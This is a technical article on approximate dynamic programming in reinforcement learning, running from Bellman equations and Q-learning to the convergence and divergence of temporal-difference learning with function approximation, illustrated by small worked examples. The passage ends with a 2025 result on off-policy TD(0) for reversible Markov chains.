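# Approximate dynamic programming in reinforcement learning: estimating value and Q-functions, and how the estimates fail

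## Value functions, dynamic programming and why they are approximated

Approximate dynamic programming is a family of methods for choosing sequences of actions when outcomes are uncertain and the consequences of an action may arrive much later. The methods estimate how much future reward will follow from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it, and then favour the actions with the highest estimates. Exact dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, computes these quantities with one table entry per situation. Most practical problems have far too many situations for a table, so researchers fit a formula or a neural network instead. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, often depends on these approximations. *A Survey of Reinforcement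 Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning algorithms have no global guarantee of convergence when they use approximations instead of tables.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of sets of states s and actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′, a reward function R(s,a) that gives the expected immediate reward, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The Markov assumption is that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that matters for the future. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

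From any moment on, the agent collects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore interpret γ as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or simply a device that keeps an infinite sum finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

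The state-value function V^π(s) is the expected return from s under the policy π. The action-value function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following π from then on. V*(s) and Q*(s,a) are the same quantities under the best policy. In a finite MDP, at least one policy is best in every state, so "the best policy" can be defined without specifying a starting state.

The value of a state depends on the policy the agent follows. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In either state, the action "take" ends the episode, with a reward of 1 in A and 2 in B, while "wait" gives no reward and moves the agent to the other state. If the agent always takes, V(A) = 1. If it always waits, it never receives a reward, so V(A) = 0. If it chooses between the actions with a fair coin, V(A) = 0.5 + 0.45V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.45V(A), so V(A) is about 1.19. The best policy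 waits in A and takes in B, so V*(A) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the reward in B were 1 instead of 2, the best policy would take in A immediately, and V*(A) would be 1.

A state's value is therefore defined only relative to a reward function and a policy. It is the expected return from following that policy from that state, so changing the policy or the reward function can change the value even if the state stays the same.

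### The Bellman equations and value iteration

The return has a recursive structure: it equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations gives an equation that ties each state's value to the values of its successors:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

For a fixed policy this is a system of linear equations, one per state. The two coin-flip equations above are an instance. For the best policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

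V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The justification is what Bellman, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must themselves form an optimal policy for the state it led to. The same reasoning applied to actions gives

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

and V*(s) is the largest of the Q*(s,a).

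The right-hand side of the equation for V* also works as a recipe. Put in any guess V, and out comes a new function, TV. The map T is the Bellman operator, and V* is its fixed point: TV* = V*. Value iteration starts from an arbitrary table and applies T over and over. In the example, starting from zero:

| Sweep | V(A) | V(B) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | max(1, 0.9 × 0) = 1 | max(2, 0.9 × 0) = 2 | 0.8 |
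| 2 | max(1, 0.9 × 2) = 1.8 | max(2, 0.9 × 1) = 2 | 0 |
| 3 | max(1, 0.9 × 2) = 1.8 | max(2, 0.9 × 1.8) = 2 | 0 |

The table has reached V*(A) = 1.8 and V*(B) = 2. The four action values follow:

- Q*(A, take) = 1
- Q*(A, wait) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- Q*(B, take) = 2
- Q*(B, wait) = 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62

Suppose an agent has only V* and is in state A. To choose an action, it also needs a model of the world, R and P, to know that "take" gives a reward of 1 and "wait" leads to B. An agent with Q* can compare the action values, 1 for "take" and 1.8 for "wait", and choose to wait. These values already include the one-step look-ahead, so the agent doesn't need to know where any action leads. But the table is larger, because it needs an entry for every action in every state.

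Convergence in this example could be luck. A short argument shows that it is not. Take any two value functions V and W, and let d be the largest gap |V(s) − W(s)| over all states. For a single action, the two bracketed expressions in the Bellman equation share the same reward, so they differ only by γ times an average of V − W over next states, which is at most γd. The maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. Hence

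|TV(s) − TW(s)| ≤ γd for every state s.

The operator multiplies the largest gap by at most γ, which makes it a contraction. Setting W = V* shows that after k sweeps the largest error is at most γᵏ times the initial one. V* is also the only fixed point, because the operator would have to both preserve and shrink the gap between two different fixed points. Cutting the largest error by a factor of 100 takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, but this bound rises to 459 at γ = 0.99.

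Policy iteration finds the same answer by computing the exact value function of the current policy, switching each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeating until nothing changes. Starting from "always wait" in the example, all values are 0, so the first improvement switches both states to "take". That policy has values of 1 in A and 2 in B. Waiting now looks better in A (1.8 against 1), while taking still looks better in B (2 against 0.9). The next evaluation gives 1.8 and 2, and the algorithm stops because no further switch helps. It must always stop eventually, because each change strictly improves the policy and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Kaelbling and colleagues report that in practice policy iteration needs fewer rounds than value iteration, but each round takes more computation because it includes solving the linear equations.

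### Learning the table from experience

Both algorithms need P and R. A learning agent usually has neither; it has a stream of observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, uses each transition as a noisy sample of the Bellman equation. Its simplest form, TD(0), estimates the value of a fixed policy by

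V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a small step size, or learning rate. The bracket is the TD error. The target r + γV(s′) contains a real reward and an estimate, and this use of one estimate to correct another is known as bootstrapping.

In the example, suppose α = 0.5, the estimates start at zero, and the policy waits in A and takes in B. In the first episode, the update at A changes nothing because V(B) is still 0; then V(B) rises to 1. In the second episode, V(A) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 and V(B) rises to 1.5. The reward at B affects V(A) only through V(B), so V(A) starts to change one episode later than V(B).

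To choose actions without a model, the agent needs Q, and there are two standard ways to learn it. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) waits until the agent has chosen its next action a′:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis, uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

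The difference matters because a learning agent has to explore. Suppose the table already holds the four correct values, and the agent waits in A and then, to explore, waits again in B. SARSA's target for waiting in A is 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.458, while Q-learning's is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the agent keeps choosing the worse action one time in ten, SARSA settles on about 1.756 for waiting in A, which is the correct value under that policy.

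SARSA is on-policy because it evaluates the policy that generates the data, while Q-learning is off-policy because it evaluates the best policy using data from another policy. Singh et al. explain that only off-policy algorithms may use hypothetical actions in their updates, and that a convergence proof for an on-policy algorithm must specify the exploration in more detail because the actions taken affect the updates. SARSA converges to Q* only if exploration fades over time, slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

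In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved the central theorem for Q-learning, which Sutton described at the time as the first complete proof that the algorithm converges. Every entry Q(s,a) converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1 under three conditions: rewards are bounded; the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often; and, for each state and action, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. A rate of 1/(i+1) on the i-th visit meets the last condition. The infinite sum lets the estimates move any distance from a bad start, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. The transitions don't have to form a continuous path and can come in any order from any source, as long as every state-action pair keeps appearing.

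The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience and its learning rate. The cards are stacked in order, with the initial Q values on the bottom card. To play action a in state s, the player discards cards from the top until one matches s and a, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's learning rate. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards beneath. If it lands tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value written there. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning table after n experiences contains exactly the optimal action values of this game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real world, so the table approaches Q*.

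One step in that argument depends on the table. A new experience with (s,a) adds a card that affects only that state-action pair, and it changes only that pair's entry in the table, so the game and the table still match. If a single parameter determined several entries, one update would change them all, and the game and the table would no longer match. Watkins and Dayan state this restriction and note that Watkins's thesis had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

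Even where the theorem applies, convergence can be slow. QuantEcon's *Approximation and Learning*, a chapter from a textbook on dynamic programming, prices an asset in a 25-state model by updating one state at a time along a simulated path, which is essentially TD(0). The estimates closely match the exact solution after 50 million updates. They converge most slowly for states at the edges of the range, because the simulation rarely visits them. Rawat notes that exact dynamic programming converges geometrically and sampled methods more slowly. In Rawat's simulations, the exact method generally matches or beats the sampled one wherever both are feasible. Sampling is useful for problems where exact computation is infeasible.

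### Why tables give way to formulas

A table with one entry per state quickly becomes too large, because the number of states multiplies with each variable that describes the situation. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) calculated that with 100 grid points per variable, a table needs 100 entries for one variable, a million for three and 10 billion for five. Faster computers can handle only a few more variables. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, and a learner using a table would have to visit each one many times, because an entry carries no information about neighbouring states.

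Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing the value function as a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves, so that only the coefficients had to be kept. At each stage, they computed new values at a few well-chosen points, converted those values into coefficients, and used the resulting curve wherever the next stage needed a value. With polynomials up to degree 5, a function of five variables takes 252 coefficients instead of 10 billion table entries; up to degree 10, it takes 3,003. They described this as trading computing time for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist". Their numerical test was a control problem with one state variable. After six stages, the polynomial gave 1.782 at one end of the range and 8.666 at the other, while the grid gave 1.77 and 8.67. The agreement is good, but the function was smooth and had only one variable, so a table would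 have worked as well.

In the same year, Arthur Samuel of IBM published a checkers program that learned from play how to score positions. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces, and the program adjusted the weights to move a position's score towards the score produced by searching some moves ahead. The program was using bootstrapping with function approximation three decades before the theory was developed. Samuel's method had no explicit reward for winning, so a program that gave every position the same score would have been perfectly self-consistent. Samuel guarded against this by fixing a large weight on the piece advantage, so that the scores depended on which side had more pieces.

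The lines of work came together in the late 1980s and 1990s. TD learning and Q-learning made the connection between trial-and-error learning and dynamic programming explicit, and a backgammon program showed how well a neural network trained this way could play. In 1996 Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis published a book on the theory, *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, in which "neuro" stands for neural networks.

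The modern notation is a small generalisation of the polynomials. Describe each state by a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and estimate the value as

V̂(s,w) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

with adjustable weights w. This is a linear approximator: linear in the weights, whatever the features look like. A table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. A neural network goes further and computes its features with weights of its own, so that training shapes the description of the state as well as the final sum. Either way a few weights serve many states. Experience in one state then changes the estimates in others, which is the whole purpose and also the source of the trouble.

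Adapting TD(0) to weights requires a choice. The natural aim is to make the squared TD error small. Write δ = r + γV̂(s′,w) − V̂(s,w), and let ∇V̂(s,w) stand for the gradient, the list of rates at which the estimate at s changes with each weight. Ordinary gradient descent on ½δ² gives

w ← w + αδ [ ∇V̂(s,w) − γ∇V̂(s′,w) ]

The second term appears because the target also depends on the weights. TD learning leaves it out:

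w ← w + αδ ∇V̂(s,w)

This is the semi-gradient update. It treats the target as fixed, although updating the weights may change it. With a separate feature for each state, it reduces to tabular TD(0). Q-learning has the same form, with Q̂ in place of V̂ and a maximum in the target.

The term is worth dropping because it can pull a correct estimate away from its true value. Suppose the estimates in the example are V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 2, the second of them correct, and the agent waits in A. The TD error is 1.8. With α = 0.1, the semi-gradient update raises V(A) to 0.18 and leaves V(B) unchanged. The full gradient update raises V(A) by the same amount but also lowers V(B) to 1.838, so the correct estimate for the later state becomes less accurate in order to agree better with the wrong estimate for the earlier one. Later visits to B would correct V(B) again, but learning would take longer.

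The semi-gradient is generally not the gradient of any fixed quantity, so the usual argument that small downhill steps must reach the bottom does not apply. The contraction argument does not automatically carry over either, because it covers only the operator T, and each round of learning now applies T and then approximates the result with a function of the available form. QuantEcon shows that the combined step is still a contraction if the approximation never increases the largest gap between two functions. Weighted averages of values at grid points meet this condition, but least-squares fits generally do not.

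The mix of states and actions in the data also matters more with function approximation. In a table, the mix affects how fast each entry converges, but not the values Q-learning converges to. A function with shared weights usually cannot be accurate everywhere, so the mix determines which states it fits well and which it fits poorly. Off-policy data can weight the fit towards states that the evaluated policy would seldom visit. The estimates can diverge when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined, which researchers call the deadly triad.

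### What an imperfect value function costs

Suppose the learning has nevertheless gone well, and V̂ lies within ε of V* in every state. The agent acts greedily: in each state it picks the action with the largest R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′). How much return can it lose compared with the best policy? Bertsekas gave a bound in a 1987 textbook, and Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened it by a factor of γ. The loss in any state is at most

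2γε/(1−γ)

To prove the bound, let z be the state with the largest loss L, let a be an optimal action there, and let b be the greedy one. Under V̂, b looks at least as good as a. The estimates of next-state values may be up to ε too low for a and up to ε too high for b, and the discount multiplies both errors by γ. So b is worse than a by at most 2γε if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In fact the agent keeps acting greedily, which adds at most γL to the loss because no state loses more than L. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

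For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 19.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so this error may reduce the return by about a fifth of that maximum. The agent loses at most 0.198 on each step, but it may repeat the mistake forever. If the error of at most ε is in Q instead of V, Singh and Yee's bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ), or 20 here. The factor γ disappears because the agent compares the estimated Q-values directly, without a discounted look-ahead.

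The chapter *Upper bounds on policy loss* calls the bound quite likely loose. That is fair for a typical problem, but the bound is exact in the worst case. Suppose a state has two actions. "Leave" gives a reward of 0 and leads to a final state worth 0, while "stay" gives a reward of −0.198 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.99, the best policy leaves at once, and both states have a true value of 0. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 too low for the final state and 0.1 too high for the current state. Leaving then has an estimated value of 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.099, and staying has the same estimated value, −0.198 + 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.099. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of staying receives −0.198 on every step, for a total discounted loss of 19.8, which equals the bound.

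The states A and B show a milder version, in which the loss appears abruptly. If V̂(B) is correct, V̂(A) can be anything up to 2.22 without changing the greedy policy. At 2.23, an error of 0.43, waiting in B has an estimated value of 2.007, compared with 2 for taking. The agent then waits in both states for ever and collects nothing, so the loss in B is the full 2, against a bound of 7.74. A small change in the estimate can therefore make the greedy policy useless, and you can't tell from the size of the error alone whether this has happened.

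Singh and Yee also caution that a policy can have a small loss and still fail at its task. For example, if the only reward is a reward of 1 at a goal fifty steps away, then with γ = 0.9 the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches it loses only about 0.005.

The bound is also hard to use in practice, because computing ε requires V*, which the agent doesn't have. A substitute is δ, the largest change that applying the Bellman operator once more to V̂ would make in any state. The contraction property implies ε ≤ δ/(1−γ), which Singh and Yee credit to Evan Porteus. Substituting this into the bound gives 2γδ/(1−γ)², or 19,800δ at γ = 0.99. Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird found a much tighter bound for value iteration. Once two successive value functions differ by less than e in every state, the greedy policy for the latest one loses at most 2γe/(1−γ), or 198e at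 the same γ. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend this result as a stopping rule.

All these results assume that the approximation is already good. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended them under the same assumption to agents that plan for the worst outcome instead of the average one. Whether learning with shared weights ever reaches a small ε is a separate question. In 1994, Singh and Yee had few theorems on it, but they had informal reports from other researchers who were finding it quite difficult to make dynamic programming work with common function approximators.

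## Two states sharing one weight: when temporal-difference learning converges

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a two-state example of TD learning small enough to check by hand. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. There are no choices to make, so there is only one policy to evaluate. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The two states share a single weight w and have features 1 and 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. Setting w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

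On a transition from state 1 to state 2, the TD error is 2γw − w. The feature of state 1 is 1, so the semi-gradient update changes w by α(2γ−1)w. On a transition from state 2 to itself, the TD error is 2γw − 2w and the feature is 2, so w changes by 4α(γ−1)w. With γ = 0.9, the first update moves w away from zero by 0.8αw and the second moves it back by 0.4αw. Whether w converges depends on how often each update happens.

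If the learner updates only state 1, w grows whenever γ > 1/2. If it updates both states equally, the two changes add up to α(6γ−5)w, and w grows whenever γ > 5/6. If it follows the chain, it updates state 1 once and state 2 ever after, and w shrinks towards zero for every γ below 1. Starting from w = 1 with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1:

| Step | State 1 only | Both states at each step | Following the chain from state 1 |
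|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 46.9 | 7.11 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 50.5 | 0.02 |

An update at state 1 moves the estimate w towards the target 1.8w. But raising w by 0.1 raises the target by 0.18, so the gap widens. A smaller step size slows the growth without stopping it. At state 2, the estimate changes more than its target, so each update there narrows the gap.

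### The deadly triad

The growth needs function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, and removing any one of them stops it.

Without function approximation, each state has its own table entry. An update at state 1 moves its entry towards 0.9 times the entry for state 2 and leaves the entry for state 2 unchanged. If the learner never updates state 2, the estimates may be wrong, but they cannot grow without bound. If it updates both states, both entries go to zero.

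Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is always zero. An update at state 1 changes w by −αw and an update at state 2 changes it by −4αw, so w shrinks under any mix of the two. With on-policy data, the learner updates each state as often as the chain visits it, as in the last column of the table.

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* state the rule as "Any two are OK, but not all three". They add that the instability can occur even with a linear approximator, a fixed policy to evaluate and a known model. The two-state example has all of these features and no randomness, so neither noise nor exploration can be the cause.

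The triad makes divergence possible, not certain. At γ = 0.4, w shrinks under every mix of updates. Bootstrapping is also a matter of degree. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate, and the method TD(λ) averages the n-step returns for all n, giving the n-step return the weight (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0 this is TD(0), and with λ = 1 it is the full return, with no bootstrapping. In the example the chain is in state 2 after any number of steps, so the n-step target is 2γⁿw from either state. The average of these targets is 2κw, where

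κ = γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ)

TD(λ) therefore behaves here like TD(0) with the smaller discount factor κ. At γ = 0.9, the weight stops growing once λ exceeds 4/9 if the learner updates both states equally, or 8/9 if it updates only state 1.

### The average update and where it stops

The same calculation works for any number of states and weights. A fixed policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain with a matrix P of transition probabilities and an expected reward r(s) in each state. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the states' feature vectors, so that Φw lists all the estimates. Let d(s) be the share of updates that state s receives, and D the diagonal matrix of these shares. The average TD(0) update is then α(b − Aw), with

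A = ΦᵀD(Φ − γPΦ) and b = ΦᵀDr

In the two-state example, A is the single number d(1)(1−2γ) + 4d(2)(1−γ), and w shrinks if A is positive. A is positive only if state 1 receives less than a third of the updates at γ = 0.9, or less than 4% at γ = 0.99. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, assigns 99% of the updates to state 1 at γ = 0.99 and obtains A ≈ −0.97. The correct answer w = 0 is still an equilibrium, but w moves further from 0 if it starts at any other value.

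With several weights, the usual sufficient condition for convergence is that A is positive definite, meaning xᵀAx > 0 for every non-zero vector x. If the step size is small enough, each average update then moves the weights closer to the equilibrium w\*, which satisfies Aw\* = b.

That equation has a useful interpretation. Written out, it is ΦᵀD(TΦw − Φw) = 0, where T is the Bellman operator of the fixed policy. No feature is correlated with the remaining Bellman error, so no change of the weights could bring Φw closer to TΦw. In other words, Φw is already the best approximation to TΦw that the features allow:

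Φw = ΠTΦw

This is the projected Bellman equation. The projection Π takes any value function to the nearest one that the features can represent, measuring distance by squared error weighted by d(s).

The tabular convergence proof relied on T shrinking the largest error, but the projection can increase that error again. In the example with w = 1 and γ = 0.9, T turns the estimates (1, 2) into (1.8, 1.8). With equal weights, the nearest representable pair is (1.08, 2.16). T therefore reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8, and the projection raises it to 2.16. For the root-mean-square error, T raises it from 1.58 to 1.80, and the projection lowers it to 1.71. A convergence proof needs one measure of error that T shrinks and the projection does not increase.

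### Why on-policy learning converges

The chain itself supplies this measure. Its stationary distribution μ(s) is the fraction of time it spends in each state in the long run. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, measured the size of a function U by

‖U‖ = √( Σₛ μ(s)U(s)² )

and proved that linear TD(λ) converges with probability 1, for every λ from 0 to 1, under these conditions:

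- The policy stays fixed, and the updates follow a single endless run of the chain.
- The chain can get from any state to any other, and has a unique stationary distribution with μ(s) > 0 everywhere.
- No feature is a linear combination of the others.
- The step sizes are positive, never increase and do not depend on the data. Their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

These conditions are sufficient for a finite chain. If the state space is infinite, the rewards and features must also have finite variance under μ, and the chain must converge to its stationary distribution fast enough.

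The proof first shows that T is a contraction in this norm. If two value functions differ by U, applying T makes them differ by γPU. In each state, PU is the average of U over the possible next states, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. So ‖PU‖² is at most the average of U² over next states. If a state is drawn from μ, its successor also has distribution μ, so this average equals ‖U‖². Applying T therefore multiplies the norm of a difference by at most γ. This argument fails off-policy because the successors can have a different distribution from the states being updated. In the two-state example with equal sampling, half of the updates start in state 1, but all updates end in state 2, where the estimate is larger.

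On-policy, the projection's weights d(s) equal μ(s), so Π is orthogonal in the same norm in which T contracts. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖ΠU‖ cannot exceed ‖U‖. The combined step ΠT therefore also contracts by a factor of γ and has exactly one fixed point. For TD(λ), the factor is κ.

We still need to show that small, noisy updates reach this point. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) gives a short version of the main step for TD(0). Let ξ be the difference between the limiting estimate and the current one in a state drawn from μ, and ξ′ the same difference in the next state. The inner product of the average update with w\* − w is α times the expectation of ξ² − γξξ′. Because ξ and ξ′ have the same distribution, the expectation of ξξ′ is at most that of ξ². The inner product is therefore at least α(1−γ)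 times the mean of ξ², so the average update points towards w\*. This makes A positive definite, and a general theorem on noisy iterations with decreasing steps completes the proof.

Strictly speaking, the two-state chain does not meet the conditions, because it never returns to state 1. Suppose that state 2 leads back to state 1 with probability p. The average on-policy update is then

−αw(4(1−γ) + p)/(1 + p)

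which shrinks w for every p. At p = 1 the chain alternates between the two states, so the learner updates both equally often, and w still shrinks. Equal updates caused growth in the original example only because the original chain does not visit the states equally.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse, which extends the two-state example. Suppose the sampling shares are fixed without regard to the chain, and the state with the largest share has feature 1, another state has feature 2, and the rest have feature 0. If the chain spends nearly all its time in the state with feature 2, TD(0) diverges for any γ above 5/6. The stationary distribution is usually unknown, so the practical way to sample from it is to run the policy and update each state as the chain visits it.

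### How good the limit is

The limit solves the projected equation, which is generally not the same as being the best approximation to V^π. Let e be the distance from the limit to V^π in the μ-weighted norm, and e₀ the smallest distance that any choice of weights could achieve. The 1997 theorem guarantees

e ≤ e₀(1−λγ)/(1−γ)

To prove it, go from the limit to V^π by way of the projection ΠV^π. The first leg is at most κe long, because ΠT^(λ), the projected operator for TD(λ), takes the limit to itself and V^π to ΠV^π. The second leg has length e₀. So e ≤ κe + e₀, which rearranges to the bound. V. Papavassiliou pointed out that the two legs are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives e² ≤ κ²e² + e₀² and a tighter bound:

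e ≤ e₀(1−λγ)/√((1−γ)(1+γ−2λγ))

| γ | λ | Original factor | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 7.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.39 |

At λ = 1 both factors are 1, and the limit is the best approximation. If the features can represent V^π exactly, e₀ is zero and TD(λ) converges to V^π for any λ.

These bounds apply to an average error. The bounds on lost return in the previous section depend on the largest error over all states, which the average constrains only weakly. A state that the chain visits once in 10,000 steps can have an error 100 times the root-mean-square error.

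*A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) shows how poor a TD(0) limit can be. A chain starts in state 50 and moves down one state at a time until it stops at state 0. The values are undiscounted costs, so lower is better. The approximator estimates the cost from state i as iw. The first step, from state 50 to state 49, costs −49, and every other step costs 1. The true cost is therefore 0 from state 50 and i from each state i below 50.

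TD(1) fits these costs by least squares and gets w = 0.94, which is close to right everywhere except at state 50. For TD(0), the temporal difference on leaving state i is the cost of that step minus w, and the update multiplies it by the feature i. TD(0) therefore converges to an average of the step costs in which step i has weight i. The cost of −49 has the largest weight, so w is −0.96. From state 49 the true cost is 49, TD(1) estimates 46 and TD(0) estimates −47. Anyone using the TD(0) estimates to choose among states 1 to 49 would rank them in the reverse of the correct order. This happens even though all the data are on-policy and the algorithm converges. The discounted bound does not limit the error here, because its factor for λ = 0 goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

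This seems to favor λ close to 1, but results in practice were less clear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite experiments in which smaller values sped up learning considerably, and Bertsekas notes that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program played better after training with a small λ than with a large one.

### A nonlinear approximator that diverges on-policy

The theorem also requires the estimates to be linear in the weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a chain of three states in a ring. At each step the chain stays where it is or moves to the next state, with probability 1/2 each, so it visits all three equally often. All rewards are zero. The approximator has one parameter. As it increases, the three estimates, plotted as a point in space, spiral slowly outwards from the origin.

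Applying the Bellman operator to a point on the spiral multiplies its distance from the origin by γ/2 and rotates it 60 degrees about the origin. TD(0) cannot move the estimates straight to this target, because changing the parameter only moves them along the spiral. The spiral is almost perpendicular to the line from the estimates to the origin, so the rotation affects the parameter much more than the contraction does. The update therefore moves the estimates forwards along the spiral, which takes them farther from the origin. The next target is again 60 degrees ahead, so the parameter and the estimates grow without bound.

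The learner in this example samples on-policy, so the rule that any two parts of the triad are safe together holds for linear approximators but not for all nonlinear ones. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their approximator somewhat contrived and left open whether standard neural networks could behave the same way.

### Solving for the fixed point directly

Since the limit satisfies Aw = b, a learner can estimate A and b from data and solve for w. Least-squares TD (LSTD), which Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto introduced in 1996, does this by summing φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ and φ(s)r over the observed transitions and solving the resulting linear system. Boyan, in *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning*, writes that LSTD avoids ordinary TD's inefficient use of data and its need for a hand-tuned step size. But LSTD's computation per transition grows with the square of the number of features,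 while TD's grows linearly.

LSTD also removes the divergence in the two-state example. With one transition from each state and γ = 0.9, the sum for A is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 and the sum for b is 0, so LSTD gives w = 0 directly. Schoknecht and Merke note in *Convergent Combinations of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that LSTD can find solutions where the iterative method diverges, but that it fails if the matrix is singular (has no inverse). In the example, this happens at γ = 5/6, where the two contributions to A cancel.

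When the matrix is nearly singular, the solution exists but may be useless. If leaving state 1 in the example instead gives a reward of 1, the true values are 1 and 0, and the best fit with equal weights is w = 0.2. The projected equation gives w = 1/(5−6γ). At γ = 0.9 this is −2.5, so the estimates are −2.5 and −5. At γ = 0.83 it is 50, so the estimates are 50 and 100, and the root-mean-square error is about 124 times the smallest possible. The tighter bound would limit this factor to 1.8 on-policy.

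Ordinary TD(0) converges to the same estimates at γ = 0.83, because A is still slightly positive. So convergence in off-policy learning doesn't show that an estimate is good. Kang shows that holding the targets fixed for a while, as the target networks of deep Q-learning do, doesn't change the fixed point, so it doesn't improve the estimates TD converges to.

### Rates of convergence and weaker assumptions

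The 1997 theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Bhandari and colleagues derived explicit rates by treating TD(0) much like true gradient descent. They began with a noise-free version that applies the average update at every step. With features of length at most 1 and a step size of (1−γ)/4, the squared distance to w\* after N steps is at most

exp(−(1−γ)²ωN/4)

times its initial value. Here ω is the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ, and it is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. Reducing the squared distance a hundredfold takes at most about 1,840/ω steps at γ = 0.9, and 184,000/ω at γ = 0.99.

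With independent noisy samples, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N if the step sizes are chosen to suit ω. Taking larger steps and averaging the weights over time is more robust. The error bound then shrinks only as 1/√N, but neither the step sizes nor the bound depends on ω.

Real data come from one run of the chain, so successive samples are correlated. Correlation can slow learning, and it can also bias the result. In 1996, László Györfi and Harro Walk gave an example of a related linear algorithm in which correlated noise makes the averaged weights converge to the wrong limit under any constant step size. For TD(0), Bhandari and colleagues found that correlation multiplies their bounds by roughly the time the chain takes to get close to its stationary distribution. Their proof covers only a variant that projects the weights back into a fixed ball after every step. *A Single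 Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* (2026) removes the projection and obtains both the robust and the fast rate from one step size with averaging.

Other recent work relaxes the sampling condition. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, asked how far the data can depart from the evaluated chain before unmodified TD(0) loses its guarantee. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. For each pair of neighbouring states, take the probability of moving one way divided by the probability of moving back. If these ratios differ between the two chains by at most a factor c, TD(0) converges for any linearly independent features as long as

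γ < 2/(c+1)

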